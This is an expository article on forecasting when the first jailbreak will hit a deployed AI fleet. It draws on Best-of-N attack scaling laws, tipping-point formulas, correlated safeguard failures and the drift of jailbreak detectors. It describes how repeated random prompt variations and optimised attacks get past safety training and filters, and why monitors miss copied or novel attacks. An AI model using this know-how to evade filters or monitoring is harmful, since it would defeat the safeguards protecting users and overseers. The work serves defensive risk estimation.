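As before, an entry below a second means that the first jailbreak comes as soon as the model can write an answer. Even a small gap near the boundary brings back the slow Gumbel behaviour, in which a thousandfold increase in users shortens the wait only about threefold. Testing before release may create such a gap, because developers fix the failures that ordinary prompts trigger. Users who start almost at the boundary would then be rare or absent, at least until someone finds a kind of prompt that the testers missed.

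The distribution of starting distances near zero also matters. If the share of users within distance y is proportional to y^m for small y, the Weibull shape is m/2 for a random walk and m for steady movement. With m = 2, a random walk also gives the exponential law. Madrid and Lawley show that for certain starting distributions the fastest time is exactly exponential at every N, even though the searchers move at random.

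They also find that at moderate N, the first arrival time depends only on N and the average search time, not on starting positions. A forecast that ignores differences in users' starting points could therefore work while the deployment is small but fail as it grows.

### A formula for when a conversation tips

In these models, "distance from a jailbreak" is an abstract quantity. The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo have proposed a way to measure something similar inside a language model. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) gives an early version for a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier words when a model chooses the next one. Johnson and Huo extend it to whole models in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026).

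Language models represent text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Johnson and Huo use a vector C for the conversation so far, B for typical desirable continuations and D for typical undesirable ones. They obtain B and D by running example phrases through the model and averaging the results. The dot product of two vectors measures how strongly they align, so the quantity

x = C · (D − B)

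is positive when the conversation aligns more with undesirable text than with desirable text. Their formula for the number of desirable sentences or phrases before the model's output turns undesirable is

n* = [C · (D − B)] / [B · (B − D)] × exp(B · (C − B))

If x is positive, the formula does not apply and the output tips at once, so n* is 0. If x is negative, the output starts out desirable. It never tips if B · (D − B) is negative, but it tips later if B · (D − B) is positive, because each desirable sentence then pulls the conversation towards undesirable text.

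The formula is deterministic for a given conversation, so any randomness in the first-incident time would have to come from differences between conversations or from random sampling of answers. Without sampling, if a share s of all conversations begins with x above zero, the number of conversations until the first shift is geometric with mean 1/s, as for new queries. For conversations that begin slightly below zero, n* is roughly proportional to the distance from the boundary, so they behave like users who advance steadily from different starting points, which gives a shape of 1. In a large fleet, this shape is irrelevant because n* is a whole number, and the first shift would almost certainly happen in a conversation where n* is 0.

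Johnson and Huo tested whether the formula correctly predicts if a shift is immediate or delayed. They used three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, and seven models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The formula gave the right class in 19 of 21 cases. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test checks only the class, not the value of n*, and the 21 cases are not independent, since all seven models got the same three questions. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, which treats tipping as a first crossing of a boundary, list this dependence and an imbalance between the classes among their caveats. They also say that the theory does not cover every way a model can fail.

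In a separate simulation, Johnson and Huo generated text with one full transformer block, the repeating unit of these models, from 50 random starting configurations. The output tipped after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 in the simplified calculation. The timing was stable in this artificial example, but that does not show how well the formula would predict the timing of a shift in a commercial chatbot. For ten commercial chatbots, Johnson and Huo rely on published tests in which harmful answers appeared. Those tests show that shifts happen in these chatbots, but not that the formula predicts when.

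Many of the shifts they study are also not jailbreaks. For example, a model that says the Earth is flat has made an error, but nobody had to bypass a safeguard to cause it. Their smallest model, GPT-2, has no safety training.

They analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 conversations with 19 people harmed by such conversations. The best predictor of an undesirable next reply was the share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation (odds ratio 4.7). The conversation's length had almost no effect (odds ratio 1.04, where 1 means no effect). These people are not typical users, but if the pattern holds more widely, two conversations of the same length can carry very different risks, and counting messages is a poor way to measure exposure.

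### Many attempts at the same request

Researchers know more about repeated attempts than about starting distances. In a Best-of-N attack, an attacker sends many random variations of a harmful request until one succeeds. The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. Hughes and colleagues, who introduced the attack in 2024, found that for most models the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, 1 − ASR@N, falls roughly as a power of N once that share is small.

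If each independent attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using data from attacks on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama. For most models, the average across requests followed a power law, even though each request followed an exponential curve.

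The power law comes from the mixture. After many attempts, only requests with very small p are still unbroken. If the density of success probabilities near zero is C p^(b−1), then

share unbroken after N attempts ≈ C Γ(b) N^(−b)

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b requires this density near zero. They use the result to explain an exception in the original data, where the unbroken share for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the decline.

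Feng and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that success probabilities across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The forecast for large N is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

They made 100 attempts per request and predicted ASR@1000 for every combination of three attacks, two models and two automated judges. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points according to both the abstract and the average of the twelve entries in the results table, though the introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method, which uses each request's measured success rate as its true rate, had an error of 12.04 points. It treats a request that failed all 100 times as one that will never succeed, although many such requests succeed in the next 900 attempts.

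SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in 9 of the 12 combinations. Errors were higher when Feng and colleagues varied the number of attempts per request at random between 1 and twice the average. Real users probably spread their attempts far less evenly than that.

### Does the power law last?

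Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the power law can give way to an exponential. Their explanation concerns the safest prompts. If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the unbroken share falls as a power of N. If an attack is strong enough that even the safest prompt has some minimum chance of an unsafe answer, then

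share unbroken after N attempts ≈ constant × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where μ depends on that minimum chance and ν on how many prompts are close to it. With a minimum of 1%, the exponential factor becomes important after about a hundred attempts. Halder and colleagues found this faster fall when they added specially optimised text to prompts for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. A stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack.

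*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and the reason for the crossover. In Biroli's model, success rates are log-normal across requests, so fewer requests have success rates near zero than under any power law. The exponent therefore rises slowly with N instead of settling at a fixed value. In an attack on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000.

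Biroli fitted the model on up to 100 variations per request, then ran a separate test with 10,000. For the same Qwen model, the predicted share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.2 on average beyond the fitted range, compared with about 1.9 for the Beta distribution. This is better evidence than a good fit to the original data, since a wrong curve can also fit a short range well.

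Biroli attributes the crossover to the size of the dataset. The average over 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponentials. Once N is large enough that even the hardest request has probably succeeded, that request alone determines the curve, so the curve must fall exponentially. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the drifting power law until its hardest request determined the curve, which happened at a larger N in larger subsets. This account would also fit the Llama 3 8B exception, in which the attack had succeeded on every request.

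The subset test is strong evidence for Biroli's data, but it doesn't settle the question for Halder and colleagues' data. Biroli tested random noise and random changes to the text, and says the model does not describe attacks that improve step by step, such as the ones Halder and colleagues used to optimise their added text. Such an attack might really leave no request safe. To tell a true minimum from one caused by a small dataset, someone would have to repeat the stronger attack on datasets of different sizes and see whether the crossover moves.

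Errors by the automated judges further complicate the tail. For a smaller Qwen model, Biroli checked 500 answers by hand. Only 14% of the answers the main judge flagged as unsafe were harmful. On the 20 hardest requests, a second judge disagreed with nearly all of the main judge's flags, and only 2 of the 97 disputed answers that Biroli could classify were harmful. Much of the attack's apparent eventual success on the hardest requests was therefore due to the main judge's mistakes.

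### The first incident comes from the easy end

The disagreement about large N matters little for the first jailbreak in a fleet, which usually comes from a request that was easy to break. At large N, the easy requests have already succeeded, and ASR@N depends on the few that are hard to break.

The expected time to the first success and ASR@1000, the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts each, can rank attacks in opposite order. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini against a language model trained to write attacks and against random changes to the text. Under one judge, their fits imply mean success rates of about 27% for the trained attacker and 15% for the random changes. With a new request each time, the trained attacker would need about 4 attempts on average for its first success, and the random changes about 7. But after 1,000 attempts per request, the trained attacker had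 broken 75% of the requests and the random changes 93%. ASR@1000 would therefore wrongly suggest that the random changes are the likelier source of the first incident.

Biroli's fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows how much the easy end matters. Biroli describes each request by a barrier, which is minus the natural logarithm of its success rate. Across requests, the barrier has a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. The median success rate is therefore

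e^(−4.40) ≈ 0.012

and the mean of the log-normal distribution is

e^(−4.40 + 1.76²/2) ≈ 0.058

The second figure is slightly too high because a log-normal distribution allows success rates above 1. Capping the rates at 1 lowers the mean to about 0.05, roughly four times the median. With a new request each time, the first success takes about 20 attempts on average. Using the median success rate instead would give about 81.

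Under this fit, the easiest tenth of the requests has a 64% chance of producing the first success, while the hardest half has a chance of less than 5%. If a developer made the hardest half unbreakable, ASR@N could never rise above 50%, but the average wait for the first success would grow only from 20 attempts to 21. ASR@N depends mostly on the hardest requests. In the test with 10,000 variations, 4 of the 400 requests never succeeded, and these four have almost no effect on when the first success occurs.

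Twenty attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success if each is on a different random request, but about 34% if all are on the same random request, which is the ASR@20 that the fit implies. A published ASR curve therefore doesn't give the chance of a first incident, even for the same total number of attempts.

Because the mean depends so heavily on the easiest requests, it matters whether the log-normal fits them. For the smaller Qwen model, the fit implies a mean success rate of 5.4%, while the rate measured with the main judge was 4.4%. When Biroli counted an answer as unsafe only if both judges agreed, the fit implied 0.14% and the measured rate was 0.12%. The log-normal overestimates the mean in both cases, but by far less than the fourfold gap between mean and median in the larger model.

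The gap between the mean and median success rates widens when jailbreaks are rarer. If both judges must agree, the barrier for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a mean of 6.74 and a standard deviation of 2.25. The median success rate falls to 0.12%, but the mean falls only to about 1.3%, about eleven times the median. A small group of easy requests can therefore cause an early first failure even when a typical request looks very safe.

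None of these rates describes a deployed model. Biroli tuned the strength of the noise for each model so that the median success rate fell between 1% and 5%, high enough to measure. In tests on the smaller Qwen model, halving the noise cut the median rate from 4.5% to 0.1%. Biroli also added the noise to the numerical inputs inside the model, which users of a hosted chatbot cannot reach. Every test request came from a list of harmful ones, whereas the mean failure probability of a real fleet is an average over everything its users send, most of which is harmless.

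## What if the failures share a cause?

Multiplying the sources' chances of staying free of jailbreaks is correct only if the sources fail independently. In a single fleet they may not, because all users' prompts reach the same weights and filters, so any user can exploit a flaw in either. Attackers also read the same forums and try the same tricks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that an attack that works on one AI system also works on others from the same model family.

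Failures can still be independent when users share the same model weights. Dice from the same faulty mould may all favour six, but for anyone who knows the bias, the throws are still independent. If we knew a model's mean failure probability exactly and users chose their prompts independently, the earlier formula would hold with that probability. Dependence arises when users copy each other or coordinate, or when something unknown or changeable affects all of them. Its effect on the limit law is mild if it stays within small groups of users, but can be drastic if it extends to the whole fleet.

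### Campaigns and the effective number of users

Suppose an attacker runs 100 accounts that send nearly the same prompts at about the same time. If one account gets through, most of the others get through within minutes. Statisticians describe this kind of clustering with the extremal index θ, a number above 0 and at most 1. The formula for the first-incident time becomes

P(first > t) ≈ exp(−θ N F(t))

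so N sources behave like θN independent ones. The index is usually one divided by the average number of failures in a cluster. If failures come in clusters of 100, θ is 0.01.

Leadbetter's *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences* shows that, under general conditions, such clustering leaves the type of the limit law unchanged. The result is for maxima, but it also applies to minima if the signs are reversed. Clustering changes the scale of a Weibull limit but not its shape, and it shifts the location of a Gumbel limit. In the earlier example of a million users with a constant hazard, clusters of 100 raise the median time to the first incident from 17 hours to 69 days. The effect is much smaller when early failures are rarer. Clusters of the same size multiply the median by 4.6 with a Weibull shape of 3, and by only about 1.5 for random walks from a fixed distance.

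Herrmann, Hofert and Nešlehová (2024), in *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence*, give an example where θ can be calculated exactly. In terms of failure times, the example has a long row of users and a long row of independent hidden events, and each user fails at the earliest of k + 1 neighbouring events. One early event therefore makes k + 1 neighbouring users fail together, and θ is 1/(k + 1).

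These results require distant parts of the sequence to be nearly independent. Campaigns meet this requirement if each is small compared with the fleet and they don't coordinate with one another. A cause that affects every user violates it, and the effective number of users may then stop growing even as the fleet grows. For example, if jailbreaks happen only when the classifier breaks down, and each breakdown lets each user through with a probability of 1%, breakdowns are 100 times as frequent as any one user's failures. The fleet's first failure therefore can't come more than 100 times sooner, on average, than a single user's. Growing from 10,000 to 10 million users makes practically no difference.

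Herrmann and colleagues include a case with this structure and show that the limit need not be an extreme-value law. If we allow every kind of dependence, the limit can be any continuous distribution. For example, if all users share one onset time with distribution F, the first incident happens at that time, so its distribution is also F.

### When everyone's risk moves together

A common factor is a condition shared by all sources, such as a flaw in the model, that raises or lowers every source's risk together. Let Z be a positive random number with mean 1 that multiplies all the risks, so that Z = 2 doubles them. Once we know Z, the sources are independent, and the chance of no failure by time t is about exp(−Z N F(t)). Before we know it, we have to average over its possible values:

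P(first > t) = E[exp(−Z N F(t))]

where E stands for that average. If F has a Weibull or Gumbel limit, each value of Z gives an extreme-value law with a different scale or location, and the formula mixes them.

*Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Term in Sequences of Dependent Random Variables* (Berman, 1962) derives limits of this form for exchangeable sequences, whose joint distribution stays the same if we shuffle their members. Bruno de Finetti proved that the members of an infinite exchangeable sequence are independent once we know some hidden quantity, which here is Z.

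Herrmann and colleagues prove that the mixture is an extreme-value law only if the common factor Z is constant or has a positive stable distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its mean is infinite. If Z varies and has a finite mean, the time to the first incident therefore doesn't follow an extreme-value law. For one positive stable distribution, N sources behave like √N independent ones, so a million users are equivalent to a thousand independent users.

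Chernick's *A limit theorem for the maximum term in a particular EARMA(1,1) sequence* gives an example of the change. When the dependence parameter ρ is below 1, the maximum has the same limiting distribution as it would for independent exponential variables. At ρ = 1, the sequence becomes exchangeable and the limit is no longer an extreme-value distribution.

The mixture has a simple formula if Z follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of positive random numbers. With mean 1 and variance v,

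P(first > t) = (1 + v N F(t))^(−1/v)

If v is 1, this is 1/(1 + N F(t)). If we expect one jailbreak a day, the chance of three days without one is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If jailbreaks were independent, it would be exp(−3), or 5%.

The table compares this case with two other common factors. In the uniform case, which Herrmann and colleagues also work out, Z is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. In the last row, half of all releases are 40 times as risky as the other half, which resembles the gap in effort the UK AI Security Institute found between two models. The expected number of failures is one a day in every row.

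| Common factor | No jailbreak in the first hour | In 1 day | In 3 days | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independence) | 96% | 37% | 5% | practically 0% |
| Uniform from 0 to 2 | 96% | 43% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Gamma, variance 1 | 96% | 50% | 25% | 3.2% |
| Two types of release, 40-fold gap | 96% | 55% | 43% | 12% |

The rows agree for the first hour because the chance of at least one failure is close to the expected number of failures when that number is small. That chance can never exceed the expected number, even if the failures are dependent. Wrongly assuming independence therefore has little effect on a forecast for the first hour, but the forecast probability of a month without failures can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

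The chance of a long clean period depends on how often Z is very small, which the variance of Z alone doesn't determine. In the last row, half of all releases have a Z of about 0.05. A clean month is more than three times as likely there as in the gamma row, even though the variance is slightly lower, at 0.9.

A common factor can also stretch or shrink everyone's onset time. Herrmann and colleagues describe another of Berman's examples, in which many normally distributed quantities contain the same random component. After a suitable shift, their maximum follows a normal distribution in the limit, whereas independent quantities would give a Gumbel law. By symmetry, the logarithm of the first-incident time also has a normal limit, after a suitable shift, when log-normal onset times share a random factor in this way.

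In the earlier example of a million independent users with log-normal onset times (σ = 1), the median first-incident time is 4.8 minutes, and 90% of first incidents fall between 2.9 and 6.5 minutes. If the logarithms of any two users' times have a correlation of 0.25, the median rises to about 9 minutes and the 90% range widens to roughly 4 to 22 minutes. Adding users makes the first incident come sooner but doesn't remove the uncertainty from the shared component.

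### One release or many?

If the risk doesn't change during the deployment, Z has one value in each release. The mixture can describe a developer's uncertainty about that value before launch, or how first-incident times vary across many releases. The formula is the same for both, but a developer can learn different things from the data in each case.

Within one release, a period without failures is evidence that Z is low. In the gamma example, the chance of a failure on day one is 50%. After three clean days, the expected number of failures per day drops from 1 to 0.25, and the chance of a failure on day four is 20%. These estimates drop because the developer has learned more about Z. The model is no safer than it was at launch, and the waiting time in that release is still exponential with the same unknown rate.

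Across releases, the mixture would produce too many long waits to fit any single exponential law. A developer needs many releases to estimate how much Z varies, because each release provides only one value of Z, however many users it has. A thousand tests on one model measure its Z very precisely but provide almost no information about the next model's.

### Later on average, but more at once

A shared flaw makes a clean period more likely. For example, ten attackers each try one of ten prompts, exactly one of which works, so each attacker has a 10% chance of success. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If they all try the same prompt, that chance is 10%, but all ten succeed if the prompt works. The expected number of successes is one in both cases.

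The general argument for a common factor takes one step. Let S_Z(t) be the chance that one source has not failed by time t, given Z. Then

E[S_Z(t)^N] ≥ (E[S_Z(t)])^N

because the average of an Nth power is never less than the Nth power of the average. The left side is the chance that the whole fleet has had no failure. The right side is what that chance would be if the sources were independent but each had the same individual risk as before. Since this holds at every t, a common factor delays both the mean and the median first-incident time, or at least never brings them forward.

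A common factor makes large groups of failures more likely without changing the expected number of failures. In the gamma example with one expected failure a day, the chance of at least five failures on the first day is 3.1%, compared with 0.4% if failures were independent. The chance of at least ten is about one in 1,000, compared with one in 9 million.

The inequality holds when each source has the same F in both cases and the chance that all sources stay clean is at least the product of their individual chances. A common factor always satisfies the second condition, but positive correlation between every pair of sources does not guarantee it when there are more than two sources.

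*Exchangeable min-id sequences* (2020) notes that the members of an infinite exchangeable sequence can't be negatively correlated. Members of a finite group can be, for example if the ten attackers divide the prompts among themselves. Each still has a 10% chance, but one of them is certain to succeed. Coordination among attackers can therefore bring the first jailbreak forward or delay it, depending on whether they avoid duplicating work.

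Real flaws often violate the first condition. A software update that opens a hole every user can exploit makes users' risks dependent, but it also raises each user's risk, so the first jailbreak will probably come sooner. The inequality compares fleets with equal individual risks, so it doesn't imply that a shared flaw is beneficial.

The effect also reverses when a failure requires several safeguards to fail together. Suppose a request must get past two filters, and let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that each filter misses request x. If the filters err independently on any given request, the formula that Ghanem uses for the builders and testers of software gives

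P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the requests that are hard for one filter tend to be hard for the other. A positive covariance raises F for every user, so the first jailbreak comes sooner.

Even if only a small fraction of failures share a cause, many more attacks can succeed. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models redundant AI agents in which a fixed fraction of failures come from a shared cause that makes every agent fail at once. Similarly, suppose two filters each miss 1% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.01% of attacks get past both. If a tenth of each filter's misses have a shared cause, about 0.11% do, or about eleven times as many. If the hazard is constant, the average time to the first jailbreak is then about one eleventh as long.

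### Why copying doesn't affect the first incident

The most obvious link between jailbreaks is that people copy published ones. Copying can give a user a jailbreak sooner, but it doesn't change the first-incident time, because nobody can copy a jailbreak before someone has found it. Let Dᵢ be the time at which user i would find a jailbreak alone. With or without copying, the first-incident time is the smallest Dᵢ, which follows an extreme-value law if the Dᵢ satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

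Copying can greatly affect every incident after the first. If a fleet has one independent discovery a day on average, the second jailbreak comes a day after the first on average, but copying may bring it within minutes of someone posting the first. This can mislead a developer who estimates risk from incident counts. If a developer records 1,000 jailbreaks in a week, all copied from one post, and treats them as independent, the estimated rate is one jailbreak every ten minutes, and an equally risky next release would seem likely to fail within minutes. Counting the copies as one discovery gives a rate of one a week. The extremal index makes the same correction, since one cluster of 1,000 gives θ = 0.001.

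Copying can affect the first incident. A jailbreak from an earlier model may still work on a new one, and hundreds of people may try it on launch day. Either they all succeed almost at once or they all fail, so the old method acts as a common factor. Attackers can also share partial progress, such as which phrasings come close to working, which changes the Dᵢ themselves.

Copying can also make the first *detected* jailbreak come sooner. In the earlier example of one jailbreak a day and monitoring that catches 1% of them, the first detection takes a hundred days on average. If 1,000 users immediately copy each new jailbreak and the monitoring has an independent 1% chance of catching each copy, the developer will almost certainly detect the first jailbreak, after about a day on average. But if the monitoring cannot detect the method at all, it will miss all 1,000 copies.

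### How strongly do AI failures correlate?

Several experiments have measured how often AI systems fail together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave two copies of the same Mistral model 6,000 tasks, with the first copy passing its work to the second. Fixed rules, not an AI judge, scored the results. The copies failed 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the 2,418 tasks on which at least one copy failed, both failed on 90%.

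Part of this overlap could come from the handoff, since poor work by the first copy makes the second one's task harder. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested arrangements in which the models worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. In one of these, two copies still both failed on about 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association in every arrangement, but whether the two different models came from the same company made no consistent difference.

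Programs written by different AI systems also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program. The new study used coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed a screening test, and these programs were run on a million random inputs. On 429 of the inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

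Most of these failures came from the same geometrical error. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points, although the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. The programs in each language, taken alone, failed together on 419 inputs, nearly as many as all 48 programs combined, so writing the program in another language gave little protection. Diversity still helped despite the correlated failures, as majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The experiment covers a single specification and one program per combination of agent, model and language, so the exact numbers could differ elsewhere.

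Ghanem summarises a broader experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, which used 224 programming problems and twelve models. Majority votes among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as they would have if the programs had failed independently.

Wrong answers to exam-style questions overlap as well. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. They then compared 38 models on ten families of benchmarks, correcting for chance agreement. They measured how differently two models write by how poorly their answers to unrelated prompts compress together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten families, even after controlling for capability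 and similarity of meaning, but the association was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

All of these experiments gave the same task to both systems. In a fleet, this corresponds to two users sending the same prompt, where the overlap is probably large because the copies differ only in random sampling. But most users send different prompts. If those prompts are drawn independently from the same traffic, the geometric law still holds, however strongly two copies would agree on any one prompt. The 90% overlap therefore suggests that a second copy is a poor safeguard and that a copied jailbreak will often work again, but we can't use it to estimate a fleet's extremal index or the variance of Z.

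These experiments also involved ordinary mistakes in programs or answers, and nobody was trying to get past a safeguard. An attacker looking for a method that works repeatedly could produce more overlap than random errors do, although a provider could reduce the overlap by quickly blocking each new method.

Driverless cars are a closer analogy to a fleet, because cars with the same software meet different situations. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions on which test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. They compared the variation in each company's monthly counts with the variation expected from independent events, after allowing for mileage and a steady trend. A ratio of 1 is consistent with independence. The ratio was 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI, but only 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12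 for Zoox.

If a common factor with variance v changes from month to month and the expected count is m, this ratio is 1 + v × m. The data average about five events per company per month, and with m = 5, a ratio of 2 would require a variance of only 0.2. In the earlier example, a gamma factor with that variance gives about a 10% chance of three clean days, compared with 5% under independence and 25% for a variance of 1. Clusters of related events or changes in where the cars drove could also raise the ratio, so even these data don't prove a common factor.

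The same calculation would work for jailbreaks if developers counted the separate discoveries in each of many releases, excluded copies, and recorded how much effort went into attacking each release.

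## What if the risk rises or falls during the deployment?

During a real deployment, the number of users grows, developers add features and repair filters, and attackers learn. Each of these changes the risk for many sources at once. If we know how the risk changes, we can allow for it by rescaling time. Otherwise, the change acts as a common factor.

### A clock that runs on risk

Let r(s) be the total hazard at time s of all the sources then in use. The accumulated risk by time t is the area under this curve:

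A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds

If the sources are independent, the first-incident time M satisfies

P(M > t) = exp(−A(t))

If we measure the wait in accumulated risk instead of days, the chance that the first incident takes more than *a* units is exp(−*a*), however much the hazard rises and falls. This is the exponential law with mean 1. Accumulated risk grows quickly when the fleet is at high risk and stops growing if the developer withdraws the model.

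This result is useful only if someone can calculate A(t) in advance. Any continuous waiting time becomes exponential when measured by its own accumulated hazard, so a good fit isn't evidence for the result if the analyst worked out A(t) from the incident dates. A developer would have to calculate A(t) from traffic logs and earlier tests, then compare it with new incidents.

Data on driverless cars show how much the choice of clock, such as calendar time or miles driven, can matter. In the California records that Pan and colleagues analysed, Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times, the most of the four companies, and Zoox's did so 58 times. But per 1,000 miles, Waymo had the lowest rate (0.083) and Zoox the highest (0.593).

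### One shape, several causes

Suppose that ρ new users join every day and that each has a constant hazard λ. After t days there are ρt users, so the fleet's hazard is λρt and

A(t) = λρt²/2

If a deployment starts with no users, gains 10,000 a day, and each user has a constant one-in-a-million chance of a jailbreak per day, the total risk per day grows in proportion to time. The time to the first jailbreak then follows a Weibull law with shape 2, and its median is 11.8 days. By then the deployment has accumulated about 693,000 user-days. A deployment that starts with a million users reaches that total in about 17 hours, which is its median. Measured in user-days, the time to the first jailbreak follows the same exponential law in both deployments.

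Other patterns of growth lead to other laws, even though every user still has a constant hazard:

| Number of users at time t | Accumulated risk | Law of the first-incident date |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, N | λNt | Exponential |
| Steady growth, ρt | λρt²/2 | Weibull, shape 2 |
| Exponential growth, N₀e^(gt) | (λN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1) | Gumbel, cut off at launch |

*First passage times with fast immigration* (2025) proves a more general result for searchers who keep arriving at a constant average rate. If each searcher's chance of succeeding within a short time t of arriving grows as t^p, and arrivals are frequent, the time to the first success follows a Weibull law with shape p + 1. A two-step jailbreak (p = 2) in a steadily growing fleet would therefore give a shape of 3.

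A shape fitted to calendar dates therefore can't show why jailbreaks happen when they do. Suppose the first-incident dates of many similar releases follow a Weibull law with shape 2. Steady growth in users would explain this, and so would a two-step jailbreak in a fleet of constant size. Attackers sharing what they learn would also explain it, if the sharing raises everyone's hazard in proportion to the time since launch.

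Plotting the incidents against user-days would show whether user growth causes the rise in risk, because if it does, the law would become exponential. Telling whether two-step jailbreaks or shared learning causes the rise requires data on users who join late. Someone who joins on day 100 still has to complete both steps, but benefits immediately from a hundred days of other people's learning.

A staged release is a simple case of known growth. Suppose a developer gives a model to 10,000 users for a week and then to a million, with the same risk per user throughout. The accumulated risk after the first week is only 0.07, so the chance of no jailbreak that week is 93%. The median time to the first jailbreak is 7.6 days, about 15 hours after the full release. A first week without a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to release to everyone.

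The calculation also assumes that the early users are typical. If attackers create all the risk and half of them get into the trial, the accumulated risk reaches 3.5 and the chance of a week without a jailbreak falls to 3%.

### Repairs on a known date

Suppose the fleet has a constant hazard Λ until the developer repairs a filter on day d, which multiplies the hazard by a factor f. After the repair,

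P(M > t) = exp(−Λd − fΛ(t − d))

The survival curve has no jump on day d, but it falls more slowly from then on if f is below 1. The table shows a fleet with an expected 0.1 jailbreaks a day before any change.

| Change | No jailbreak in 7 days | In 30 days | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 6.9 days | 10 days |
| Repair on day 7 cuts the risk by 90% | 50% | 39% | 6.9 days | 55 days |
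| Repair on day 2 cuts the risk by 90% | 78% | 62% | 51 days | 84 days |
| Update on day 7 doubles the risk | 50% | 0.5% | 6.9 days | 7.5 days |

The repair on day 7 makes the mean time to the first jailbreak more than five times as long but doesn't change the median, because half of such fleets have already had a jailbreak by then. If the repair removed the risk completely, the other half would never have one, and the mean would be infinite.

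Developers often make repairs because someone has found a jailbreak. These repairs can delay the second jailbreak but not the first. Only changes prompted by something else, such as internal tests or attacks on other models, can affect the time to the first jailbreak.

Pan and colleagues recommend treating each retraining or policy change as a repair and comparing failures per unit of exposure before and after. In their driverless-car data, cars left autonomous mode less often per mile over time at two companies, with the rate falling by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. There was no clear trend at Waymo or Zoox.

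An update can also raise the risk by accident. Some safety classifiers read a model's embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent text. According to *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), these classifiers can fail abruptly once the embeddings shift by around 1% to 2%. Their confidence scores also become meaningless, so a developer might not notice the failure. The paper recommends retraining such classifiers with every model update. Its experiments used artificial shifts, so they don't show how often real updates cause this failure.

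### How fast do attacks outgrow a filter?

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a fixed detector misses jailbreaks as attacks change. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreak prompts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

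If attackers had sent the same number of jailbreak prompts every day, and every missed prompt had been equally likely to work, the hazard from missed prompts would have risen about 27-fold. If the rise had also been linear, a term in t² would account for 93% of the risk accumulated over the nine months. An analyst who looked only at dates would again find a shape close to 2, this time because the filter had become outdated.

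Retraining largely stopped the decline. When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, it missed 0.3% of jailbreak prompts over the whole period, compared with about 4% without retraining. This was as good as retraining with human labels. But when the detector started with only one week of human-labelled data, it missed slightly more jailbreak prompts with retraining on its own predictions (2.5%) than with no retraining (2.0%). These last two figures are for a looser setting that flags 1% of harmless queries.

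The retrained detector also depended on attacks changing gradually. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of automated attack that were not in the dataset. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A new type of attack can therefore make the hazard jump, even if the developer retrains every week.

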